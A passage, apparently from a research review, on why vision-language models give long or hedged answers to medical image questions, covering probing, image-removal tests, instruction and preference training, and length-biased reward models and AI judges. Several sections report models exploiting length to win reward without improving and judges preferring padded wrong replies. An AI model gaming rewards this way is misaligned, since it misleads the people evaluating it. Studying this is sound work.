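MedGemma's F1 score rose from 59 to 64 on pneumonia and from 83 to 84 on brain tumors. Gemma's rose 23 points on melanoma, to 65. The pneumonia and melanoma scores are still below the 67 that always answering "yes" would score. On breast carcinoma, performance stayed near chance, so the useful information did not reach the text, but this test cannot show whether the encoder missed it or the language model left it out.

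Researchers can test what information a model's internal vectors contain by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on them while leaving the model unchanged. Kale and Bajwa trained probes to detect pneumothorax and measured how often a diseased image scored higher than a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. On the collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the probe for Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.716, even though the model had answered "no" every time. The vectors contained a weak signal of pneumothorax that the model did not use to answer.

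Many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, so a probe can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. When Kale and Bajwa removed cases with visible drains from their main collection, the probe's score fell from 0.545 to 0.421. The outlined collection may have the same problem, although they consider it free of it, because an outline confirms only that a pneumothorax is present, and a drain may also be visible.

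*MedProb* (2026) reports more general evidence that the internal vectors of general-purpose VLMs contain usable information. Probes applied to these vectors in two models averaged about 81% accuracy on three medical VQA collections. Some of that accuracy may come from the probes learning which answers are common in those collections.

In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) probed 14 medical models layer by layer and found that the main losses were in the encoder and the language model, with smaller losses in the connector. When they trained MedGemma-1.5 to write its classification of children's chest X-rays, it was right 70.0% of the time. When they trained only its encoder, directly as a classifier, accuracy was 85.2%. The training objective can therefore limit an encoder's performance even after it has trained on medical images.

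For small liver lesions, the vision component seems to be the main bottleneck. In *ReVision3D*, adapting it raised detection to 69%, while improvements that left it unchanged raised detection to at most 37%.

### Swapping and removing the image

Several studies tested models on the same questions with and without images. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five collections of pathology questions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used 286 exam questions for specialist doctors and dentists, sorted by how much the answer depended on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used 400 questions from four medical collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

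| Test | Model | With image | Without image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini-3-Pro | 76.0 | 53.5 | 32.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| Pokrywka and colleagues, answer mainly in the image | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 72.1 | 42.9 | 20 |
| Pokrywka and colleagues, other questions | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.6 | 82.2 | 20 |
| Zafar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 34.5 | not given |

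The image raises scores by 20 to 30 points in most rows, so these models use it. But the GPT and Gemini models score well above chance without it, because the wording of a question and its options often gives clues. Pokrywka and colleagues judged that 131 of the 146 "other questions" needed both the image and the text, but removing the image lowered GPT-5.6's score on that group by only 1.4 points.

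Removing an image can also change a model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the image's content. In the test by Zafar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.5% with a blank gray image, nine points higher than with no image. So only 13 of the 22 points it lost without the image, as shown in the table, are due to the picture's content.

Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping each chest X-ray for another patient's. For the four systems that made real use of the image, swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label changed 48% to 60% of previously correct answers, when nearly all should have changed. Swapping in one with the same label changed 18% to 26%, when ideally none would have changed. A version of MedGemma that received only the text answered 55.3% of the full question set correctly, a higher score than two of the VLMs achieved with the images.

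Written information about the patient can outweigh the image almost completely. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with text from the patients' records and asked whether each case was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with both, 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. Its accuracy was still 82% when the researchers substituted an X-ray with the opposite label, but fell to 18% when they substituted contradictory text instead.

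A model that followed the text and ignored the X-ray would score about the same. The text leads to the right answer 83% of the time, so text from a patient with the opposite label should lead to the right answer about 17% of the time. GPT-5's 67% score shows that it can get some information from an X-ray, but it hardly used that information when text was available. Relying on the text is reasonable when it is more reliable than the X-ray, but dangerous if the record is wrong or out of date.

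Zafar and colleagues made the most direct comparison between medical and everyday images. When they replaced images with similar-looking ones, accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical datasets and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. This fits the idea that models use familiar kinds of images better, but it probably overstates the difference. Medical scans often look very alike, so a substitute may support the same answer, and accuracy that starts low cannot fall as far.

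### When the image itself is ambiguous

A model may be unsure because it fails to use what the image shows, or because the image does not settle the question. In the second case, a radiologist with only that image would be unsure too. A single film may not show whether a spot is an old scar or a new tumor, but an earlier film could show that the spot has not changed for years. A side view can show something that the heart blocks in a front view.

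The patient's history can also make one diagnosis clearly more likely than the others. Suppose fever and a cough raise the prior probability of pneumonia in the Bayes example to 0.6 and leave 0.2 for each of the other diseases. With the same weak image evidence, the posterior for pneumonia rises from 0.40 to 0.67. Real models can benefit too. Von der Stück and colleagues' models more than doubled their diagnostic accuracy when given basic information about the patient. But extra text only helps if it is relevant. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell by only two points.

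Comparing models with radiologists on the same images gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty comes from the model rather than the image. In a study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists answered yes/no questions about 200 chest X-rays and were right 86% and 82% of the time. The AI systems were right 50% to 73% of the time, so at least some of their errors on those X-rays were avoidable.

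However, the radiologists' answers matched on 81% of the images. Three radiologists agreed much less on a separate set of 80 cases that the researchers selected by difficulty, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some disagreement is human error, but much of it may come from films that are hard to interpret without more information. None of these chest X-ray experiments gave the models earlier scans or a second view, so they do not show how often this extra information would have settled the answer.

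### Weak vision and short answers

Poor vision is not enough to cause long or hedged answers. MedVLM-R1, a small medical model tested by Kale and Bajwa, was right 50.2% of the time, which is chance, yet its replies averaged only two tokens. It answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions and usually left out the brief explanation that the prompt asked for.

Qwen2.5-VL did explain its answers about pneumothorax, describing the sign a collapsed lung would produce and then stating without hedging that the sign was absent. Its average confidence was 97.6% on a balanced set where half its answers were wrong. In terms of the Bayes example, the visual evidence was weak, but the model still put most of its probability on one answer. So poor visual features do not always make a model uncertain, let alone make it list several diseases.

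Text-only models can also be verbose. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which Lotfinia and colleagues used for comparison, reached its limit of 2,048 tokens on 150 yes/no questions without giving a final answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it answered nearly all the questions, but only 41.5% correctly. Much of this length comes from its training as a reasoning model, which taught it to write out intermediate steps before answering.

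The best evidence comes from changing the request while keeping the model and images the same. McLaughlin and colleagues did this with the one-word instruction that cut LLaVA's non-committal rate from 72% to zero. LLaVA's encoder processes the image separately from the question, so it produced the same vectors both times. The difference must have come from how the language model responded to the request.

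## How do instruction and preference training make answers longer?

A VLM learns a default answer length from the examples used in instruction tuning. Preference training can then increase that length, because the people and AI models that judge replies tend to favor detail. The first effect is well documented in VLMs. The second is well documented in text models, and so is the preference for detail among AI judges of image descriptions, but there is less direct evidence that preference training lengthens a VLM's answers. Both effects explain long answers better than hedged ones.

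### LLaVA's example replies

LLaVA's training data are public, so readers can see where its style came from. Few example conversations about images existed in 2023, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4 write them. The version they used could not take images, so they gave it captions of everyday photographs and lists of the objects in them, with coordinates for a box around each object. GPT-4 turned this text into 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions.

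One photograph shows people loading luggage into a car. In the conversation about it, the example reply to a question about the type of vehicle is "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)," although "An SUV" would be enough. The detailed description of the same photograph takes three paragraphs and mentions the backpacks, a bicycle and the other parked cars.

This length was deliberate. GPT-4 was prompted to give detailed answers to complex questions and could use several paragraphs. One sample answer it had to imitate, about winter in a snowy city, is four paragraphs long, and the last begins "In conclusion". *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, explains that the detailed descriptions were included so that the model could produce long replies.

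Training gives the model an image, a question and the beginning of an example reply, then raises the probability the model assigns to the reply's next token. A token also marks the end of each reply, so the model learns where replies stop. If four-fifths of the examples continue after their first sentence, the model learns to give the end token a probability of about 0.2 at that point. Training does not measure whether the user needs a second sentence.

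LLaVA also trained on short texts in an earlier stage, when it learned to reproduce 595,000 image captions in response to requests for a brief description. But that stage adjusted only the connector. The language model's parameters changed only in the second stage, when LLaVA trained on the longer examples.

The evaluation also rewarded detail, because GPT-4 graded the replies for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A model trained only on the conversations scored 73.8, and one trained on all three kinds of example scored 85.1. The score rose even on simple conversational questions, from 76.5 to 83.1. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning and some from GPT-4 scoring detailed answers higher, but a single grade doesn't show how much each contributed.

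These examples probably did little to teach hedging. The prompt for the conversations instructed GPT-4 to leave out any question it could not answer confidently. One sample reply does hedge, saying that the photograph does not make clear whether a skier is skiing cross-country or downhill, but that cross-country is more likely. Still, most answers in the conversation data should be definite and written in full sentences.

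### Short and long answers from one model

InstructBLIP, another VLM from 2023, gave answers that were too short. Its training combined LLaVA's examples with VQA datasets in which most answers are a word or two. When a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes".

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this. InstructBLIP's training questions often had the bare form "Q: … A: …", which doesn't indicate how long the answer should be. Its instruction tuning also changed only the connector, which may be too small to control the length of the language model's replies. The original LLaVA did poorly on tests that required one-word answers, and tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained so few of them.

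They solved this by adding the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the short-answer questions in the training data. They also trained the language model itself, so that it could learn to link this sentence with short replies. The table gives scores on MME, a test of yes/no questions, and MM-Vet, which grades open conversation about images.

| Training data | MME | MM-Vet |
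|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's original examples | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With short-answer VQA data added | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| With the format sentence added as well | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

About three-quarters of the gain on MME came from the short-answer data and the rest from the format sentence. The MM-Vet score stayed slightly above its starting point, so the model could still hold a conversation. Neither test measures length directly, but the paper's sample replies show that the format sentence shortens answers. When asked about the color of a man's shirt, the model writes "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without the format sentence and "Yellow" with it.

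The finished model, LLaVA-1.5, trained on a larger mixture. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025) calculate in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* that open-ended conversations made up only about a quarter of its visual examples. The rest had short or strictly formatted answers, but nearly all of them came with an instruction about the format. A question without such an instruction resembles the conversational examples, so the model answers it in the same style. This is probably why an ordinary question to a LLaVA model still gets a long reply, and why the one-word instruction had such a large effect on LLaVA in the tests by McLaughlin and colleagues.

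VLMs also learn answer length from text. LLaVA-1.5's training included 40,000 text-only conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues observed that adding them made the model better at giving long, detailed replies about images. The language model inside a VLM also has its own style before any visual training. Jing and colleagues note that some language models are concise and others verbose.

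The same kind of instruction can make a model more likely to decline to answer when an image lacks the needed information. VizWiz is a collection of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, some of which do not contain the answer. Adding an instruction to write "Unanswerable" in such cases raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 11.1% to 67.8%, although its training had included only a few format instructions.

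### The same model with different data

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by DatologyAI, a company that selects and cleans training data. The company trained pairs of VLMs with the same language model and procedure, changing only the training data. One model in each pair learned from a public collection of image-text examples, and the other from the company's curated version of that collection.

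The curated data shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's average reply from 59.6 tokens to 32.5 and raised its average accuracy on 20 tests from 54.9% to 69.1%. Models with 1 and 2 billion parameters also gave shorter and more accurate replies. The curated models almost never refused to answer, so refusals do not explain the shorter replies. DatologyAI was testing its own product. The curation also changed the quality of the examples as well as their length, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that brevity makes a model more accurate. But the experiment does show that changing the training data alone can nearly halve the length of a VLM's replies without making them less accurate.

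The report also compares these models with Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its replies averaged 1,284 tokens, about 40 times as many as the curated model's, and it was right 70.4% of the time. The comparison covered eight skill areas, none of them medical. In the 2-billion-parameter versions, written reasoning gave a clear advantage in four areas, including 17 points in mathematics. In the 4-billion-parameter versions, it did so only in reading text and documents. The uncurated models did not reason step by step, and their longer answers were never more accurate.

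### How a preference for detail becomes a longer answer

Researchers call the model that learns to predict judges' preferences a reward model. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes, reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives each reply a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

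$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies the judges chose score higher than those they rejected.

Suppose two replies to a question about a chest X-ray differ in length by 150 words, and the shorter one scores 0.4 higher on quality. If the judges cared only about quality, the longer reply would win 40% of comparisons. If they also add 0.5 to a reply's score for every 100 words, the longer reply gains 0.75 on the shorter one. It is then ahead by 0.35 and wins about 59% of comparisons. At this rate, 80 extra words would cancel the shorter reply's advantage.

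A reward model trained on these choices will learn to give points for length. The next step can greatly magnify the effect. Developers train the VLM to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant $\beta$ sets how strongly they hold it back. The best solution to this problem gives each reply $y$ to a request $x$ a probability of

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

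If the two replies were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, the longer one becomes $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, times as likely as the shorter one. Of the two, the trained model would produce the longer one 97% of the time, even though the judges preferred it only 59% of the time. Real training does not reach this solution exactly, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

### Length bias in reward models and AI judges

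Early evidence came from text models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 replies with a reward model and found a strong correlation between length and score. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) replaced the learned reward with one based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. They traced the bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had picked it up from the preference data.

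Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has the same weakness. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained this way wrote longer replies than either the preferred or the rejected ones in their training data.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), exploiting style, especially length, is still the most common way for a model to earn reward without improving. The survey attributes this to reward models having to compress everything about a reply into one number, which captures length more easily than conciseness.

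Developers use AI judges to create preference data and to grade finished models. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) tested such judges on pairs of image descriptions, one correct and one wrong. Another model had lengthened the wrong description but kept its errors. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually chose the longer, wrong description. GPT-4o picked the correct one in 22% of pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 19%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

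Not every judge model favors padded replies, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges preferred text replies or expanded versions of the same replies, with positive scores indicating a preference for the longer version. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When the longer reply was actually more complete, all five judges in the study chose it at least 88% of the time.

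GPT-4o was neutral about padded text but strongly favored lengthened image descriptions, probably because it responds to apparent detail more than to word count. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using pairs of replies about images for which people had already chosen the better reply. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative reply, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. The equivalent gap for longer and shorter replies was 33 points. Among pairs of similar length, the informativeness gap shrank but was still 45 points.

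The judges also made little use of the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name is not visible in the photograph. One reply points this out, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the reply with the invented name, although the same model correctly answered that the name was not visible when asked the question directly.

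When comparing medical answers, a judge with this bias would tend to prefer "right lower lobe pneumonia with a small effusion" to "this film does not settle the question", whatever the film showed. Training on its choices would make answers longer and more detailed, but could also make them less hedged. That would fit the confident, invented findings that von der Stück and colleagues recorded better than it fits the non-committal replies that McLaughlin and colleagues reported.

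*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred verbose replies 60.1% of the time and structured ones, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Their judgments of vague replies differed from human preferences more than half the time. But a hedged reply can be specific, as in "may represent right lower lobe pneumonia", and a preference for list formatting is different from a preference for naming several diagnoses. Caveats may come more from companies' written rules than from these biases.

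### Attempts to correct the bias

The simplest correction is to charge for length. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives a version in which training maximizes the average of

$$r(x, y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

while still holding the model near its starting point. Here $|y|$ is the length of the reply and $\alpha$ is the charge per unit of length. In the chest X-ray example, a charge of 0.005 per word exactly cancels the judges' bonus. The longer reply is then behind by 0.4, and the trained model would choose it only about 2% of the time.

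Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Suppose the extra 150 words contain useful information worth 0.6, such as a comparison with an earlier film. If $\alpha$ is 0.005, the longer reply scores 0.6 higher, which matches the value of that information. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, it scores 0.15 lower, and the model learns to leave the information out.

In practice, the penalty has worked for text. With DPO, it kept replies close to their original length, and the survey reports that it improved their quality. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a study of 33 reward models in which removing the effect of length from the scores raised average performance on a standard test by about 3 points. But corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) made correct answers to mathematics questions more verbose and found that an older reward model scored the verbose versions higher, whereas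 some of the newest ones penalized them. It proposes that two equally correct answers should score the same regardless of length, so a longer answer can still score higher when it is better.

Developers of multimodal models have also tried filtering the training pairs. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for images, video and text, and removed pairs in which the preferred reply was much longer than the rejected one. Style still affected its choices. On a text benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, the model chose correctly in 87.5% of easy pairs but only 47.4% of hard ones, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

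Zang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a VLM. This preference training raised the VLM's score on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation graded by an AI judge, from 37.5 to 74.6. It barely changed the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about images, which went from 79.4 to 79.0.

They also found that the VLM's scores improved further when they left out the length filter, which they attribute to the AI judges overrating overly long replies. Developers therefore have a reason to leave the bias toward long answers in place, since correcting it can lower a model's scores on the tests that buyers and rivals use to compare models.

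Correcting the judges would remove that incentive, and several methods help do this. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both replies against the image, merge them into one reference answer and then compare each reply with it. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 66.5% to 75.8%, but an informativeness gap of 45 points remained. In the test with lengthened descriptions, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 80 examples, recorded its internal activity and added the average of that activity back in when the model judged new pairs. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 84%, but the examples contained the same trick as the test, so the gain may not carry over to other forms of padding.

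*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* points out that no one has yet repeated Singhal and Xu's length-only reward experiment with VLMs. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit of preference training in VLMs comes from longer replies. The experiments on correcting judges and reward models also don't report how the corrections affect answers about medical images.

### What raters of medical answers prefer

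Length bias is an error only if the extra words don't help the reader. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detailed replies, so a reward model that ignores length completely may not reflect what they want. This is consistent with the main set of pairs used by Zou and colleagues, in which people chose the more informative reply 68% of the time, although some of those replies were probably also more accurate.

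These were general raters, and clinicians may prefer different answers. The closest evidence is what clinicians write themselves. The trainees who created VQA-RAD and the Korean radiologists in the study by Lim and colleagues wrote only a few words at a time. This is weak evidence of how they would rate answers, because people who write briefly to save time may still prefer a long, thorough answer when comparing two.

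The conditions of rating could make this worse. A doctor comparing two replies for a study has time to read both, and may see a paragraph on the heart and ribs as a sign of care. The same doctor with a patient waiting may want only the finding. A fair test would give clinicians pairs of replies with the same correct finding, one of them padded, and have them choose between the two with and without time pressure. The experiments on length bias described here did not do this.

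## Why does an unsure model list several answers?

Text models tend to write longer responses when they are less certain, partly because they name several answers instead of one. It is less clear that uncertainty causes the lists. Any scoring rule that gives credit for mentioning the right answer also rewards lists, whereas the right-or-wrong grading in most AI tests favors a single confident guess. Training could therefore push an unsure model toward listing several answers or toward picking one.

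### Verbosity compensation

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) compares wordy answers from language models to the way people hesitate when unsure. It defines this behavior, "verbosity compensation", as giving a reply that could be shorter without losing meaning, even though the prompt asked for a concise one. A revised version appeared in November 2025 as *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*.

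They tested 14 text models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on five datasets of 410 to 500 questions each. Four of the datasets ask about long documents, such as research papers (Qasper) or books and film scripts (NarrativeQA). The fifth adapts MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so that the model writes its own answer. Every reference answer was at most three words long, and the preprint counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. The researchers sorted the verbose replies into five types:

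| Type | Question | Model's reply | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | It is very large | 3029 |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Pistacia has more species | Dracula |
| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Pig, donkey, rabbit | Bunny costumes |
| Extra detail | Who ran the NFL's fastest 40-yard dash? | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Jakeem Grant |
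| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur in a certain place? | "Disappearances folklore" | alleged phenomena |

Enumerating, which produces a multi-option answer, was more common with some models and questions than with others. It made up 48% of the sorted replies from Gemini 1.5 Flash on Qasper, but on MMLU the same model mostly repeated the question. The researchers sorted only verbose replies that were at least partly wrong, so these shares do not show how often models add harmless words to a correct answer.

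All 14 models gave some verbose replies on every dataset. The paper's headline figure of 50.40% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o averaged 29.39% over the five datasets. Llama-3-70B had the lowest average, 13.62%. The paper lists Mistral-7B's average as the highest, at 74.19%, but this must be a mistake, because none of that model's five rates is above 64%.

Verbose replies were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Concise replies scored about 12 points higher than verbose ones on average, and the largest gap was 27.61 points, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper. These gaps are notable because longer replies have more chances to include the right words. The extra words rarely contained the answer. When the researchers cut Llama-3-8B's verbose replies on Qasper to their first four tokens, recall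 fell only from 44.93 to 43.13.

The three-token rule also counts some short replies as verbose. "Disappearances folklore" is only two words, and it probably broke the rule because of its quotation marks. The published version replaced the rule with a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose labels matched the researchers' own on 93 of 100 replies. The largest gap then fell to about 24 points and the average gap to 8.57, so the token rule had probably exaggerated the difference. The published verbosity rates match the preprint's, which suggests they still come from the old rule.

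### Measuring the models' uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four of the 14 models. For three open models they used perplexity, which they could compute from the probabilities that the model gave to the $n$ tokens of its own reply:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is the reply's $i$-th token. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The measure used for GPT-3.5-Turbo compares several replies to the same question and is higher when the replies differ more in meaning.

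In all four models, uncertainty rose with reply length and jumped at around three tokens. The paper reports higher uncertainty for verbose replies on all five datasets, but its chart shows only the average across them.

The researchers argue that when no informative first token stands out, the model picks a safe word like "Average", which cannot end the reply, so the reply gets longer. When asked for the average sentence length in a dataset, Llama-3-8B gave "Average" a probability of 0.48, a quotation mark 0.29 and "15" 0.18. It wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", but the right answer was 15.5. On another question, whose answer was 34,432, it gave the first token "34" a probability of 0.98 and answered correctly.

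This explains padding better than it explains lists, because a list starts with a complete answer and the model could have stopped after "Pig". The token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model can look unsure just because it has several ways to phrase one answer. For example, a reply that opens with a quotation mark might give the same number as one that opens with "15". *U-Space* (2026) notes that measures based on these probabilities depend on a response's length and wording.

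The same problem affects VLMs. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) warns that some of its uncertainty scores could partly measure verbosity. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), repeated replies to free-form questions fell into an average of more than five groups by meaning, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 for multiple-choice questions. So part of the spread in meaning depends on the type of question.

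### Does uncertainty cause the extra words?

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation between uncertainty and wordiness, which may not be causal. A hard question might make a model unsure and separately make it wordy, for example because the answer needs more explanation. Preference training can also make replies longer whether or not the model is sure.

The paper's remedy gives a hint about the cause. A weaker model answers first, and if its reply is verbose, the program discards it and sends the question to a stronger model. With Mistral-7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.60% of the final replies on Qasper were verbose, compared with 63.81% for Mistral-7B alone and 31.79% for GPT-4o alone. (The 16.16% in the paper's abstract is the average over all five datasets.) The combination gives fewer verbose replies than either model alone because a final reply is verbose only when both models' replies are.

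If whether one model was verbose on a question were independent of whether the other was, about 15% of final replies would be verbose on average, which is close to the actual 16%. For the other two pairs of models tested, the same calculation predicts about 7%, and the actual rates were 11% and 12%. So some questions tend to make both models verbose, but much of the verbosity is specific to one model, which could reflect gaps in what each model knows or just differences in style. As a safeguard, the method misses short, confident mistakes, because they never reach the stronger model.

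These models date from 2024 or earlier, and results for newer text models depend on what the extra words are. In reasoning models, wrong replies are usually longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong replies to a set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in nearly all the models it tested, and replies that hit the length limit explained only part of it. Much of the pattern probably arises because harder problems take more steps and produce more mistakes.

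In one radiology study, response length had almost no link to accuracy. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. The median length was 280 tokens for right replies and 256 for wrong ones. When the models also received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. This is evidence against using length as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence about lists, because multiple-choice questions leave little room for listing answers.

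A better test of cause is to make a model less certain and see how its replies change. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) did this by asking five recent open text models 142 factual questions, each in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" With the detail missing, 33.7% of replies were requests for it or refusals to answer. Among the answers given, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

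The wording of the answers changed much less. The models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers to the full questions and 27.3% of those to the incomplete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) also found that text models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, even about invented people and things, and even when choosing between a wrong specific answer and a correct general one.

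There is some evidence that an internal signal of conflict can make a VLM less committal. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) gave VLMs images with matching or mismatched text and asked whether each image supported the text, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The researchers found an internal signal that distinguished mismatched pairs from matched ones. When they strengthened it, "inconclusive" verdicts rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, and the model never answered "contradicts". The effect was modest even at the highest strength.

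VLMs also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. In the same study, Qwen2-VL hedged in under 1% of cases, while InternVL2-8B was inconclusive in up to 14.8%, depending on the test condition. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini asked for clarification more often when it was uncertain, but the Qwen2.5-VL models' requests were largely unrelated to their uncertainty.

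None of these experiments on newer models measured the number of answers per reply. They show that uncertainty can make some models hedge or ask a question, but not that it makes a VLM list several diagnoses.

### When a list earns more than one answer

Suppose a model has weak visual evidence from a chest X-ray and assigns a probability of 0.40 to pneumonia, 0.30 to atelectasis, 0.20 to hemorrhage and 0.10 to a tumor. If any mention of the right diagnosis earns a full point, naming only pneumonia earns 0.40 points on average, and naming the first three earns 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90. If the scorer rejects lists, naming three earns 0, while naming only pneumonia still earns 0.40 on average.

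If an answer gets full credit for mentioning the correct diagnosis anywhere, each extra diagnosis raises the expected score by its own probability, without penalty. The best-scoring reply then names every possible disease, which is useless to a doctor. Subtracting points for each diagnosis after the first favors a shorter list. With a penalty of 0.25 points each, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 for two diagnoses and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for three, so the best reply names two.

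Published studies have scored lists in all these ways. Zhang and colleagues used a recall measure, which gives credit for any mention of the correct answer because extra words can never lower the score. McLaughlin and colleagues gave no credit to replies that hedged equally between options, and von der Stück and colleagues scored only the first item in a list.

A scoring rule can change a model's behavior only by influencing training. It may do so directly, as the reward, or indirectly, when developers keep the training methods that raise the model's test scores.

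### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI tests reward confident guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Nature published a later version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

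As an example of the behavior they want to explain, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply contained one exact date, even though the model was clearly unsure.

They propose to take points away for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

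$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when $p > t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2), and 9 points at 0.9.

The penalty's effect on the X-ray example depends on how the scorer treats lists. The table gives expected scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

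| Reply | Any mention counts, no penalty | List counts as wrong, no penalty | Any mention counts, penalty of 1 | List counts as wrong, penalty of 1 |
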